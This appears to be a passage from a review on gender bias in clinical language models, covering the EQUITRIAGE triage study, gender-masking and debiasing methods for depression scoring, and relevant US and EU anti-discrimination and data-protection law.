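A newer study, *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), tested five stronger language models on a different task, judging how urgently emergency patients needed care. It used 18,714 short case descriptions based on real hospital records. Nearly every case came in two versions, one with a woman's name and gender and one with a man's. The models changed their answer between versions in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as it did the man.

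When two versions of a question differed only in the patient's name and gender, Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer 11.7% of the time. Hiding name, age and gender reduced this to 0.5%, close to the 0.4% rate for repeating an identical question, with little loss of agreement with the hospital's own ratings. This is a simple precaution, but the test is easy to pass because hiding name and gender made the two versions practically identical. The model could still have inferred gender from a patient's medication and used it.

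Asking the models to reason step by step made all five agree less with the hospital's ratings, and made four change their answers more often when the gender changed.

For depression interviews, a clinic could remove names and gendered words such as "husband" from the transcript. It could also have the model estimate the PHQ-8 score twice, once with the patient described as a woman and once as a man, and average the two. This would cancel the effect of the label but not of other clues in the patient's words. If the model uses the recording, the voice could still reveal gender, so the clinic would have to send only the transcript or disguise the voice first.

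### Which methods need the patient's gender?

Most methods need gender labels for the training data, but some also need each new patient's gender:

| Method | Gender labels needed to build or adjust it | New patient's gender needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-sampling, feature mixing, reweighing | Yes | No |
| Worst-group training, U-Fair | Yes | No |
| Standard adversarial training | Yes | No |
| Separate thresholds or corrections | Yes | Yes |
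| Hu and colleagues' subtraction | Yes | Yes |
| Hiding gender from a language model | No | No |

A model that takes gender as an ordinary input, like one of Qureshi and colleagues' severity models, also requires each patient's gender. Methods with this requirement need a rule for people who don't give their gender or who fit neither label.

American law does not ban gender as an input to a clinical model. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits sex discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation applies this to tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025, the regulation has required providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure sex, and to reduce any risk of discrimination from using them. A clinic that sets separate thresholds for women and men should be ready to justify them. Employers, by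 contrast, cannot use different cut-off scores by sex on employment tests under the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection, so a clinic needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent or the provision of care, to process a patient's depression score. The regulation does not give gender this special protection. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to check their training data for bias, but this duty will not apply to AI in medical devices before August 2027.

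The EU directive on equal treatment in goods and services defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than a person of the other sex in a comparable situation. Its preamble allows differences in healthcare that result from physical differences between women and men. Separate thresholds for women and men that correct for base rates or reporting habits don't clearly fall under that exception, and no court appears to have ruled on them. Methods that never use a patient's gender can still cause legal problems, because the directive also prohibits neutral rules that put one sex at a particular disadvantage without good reason.
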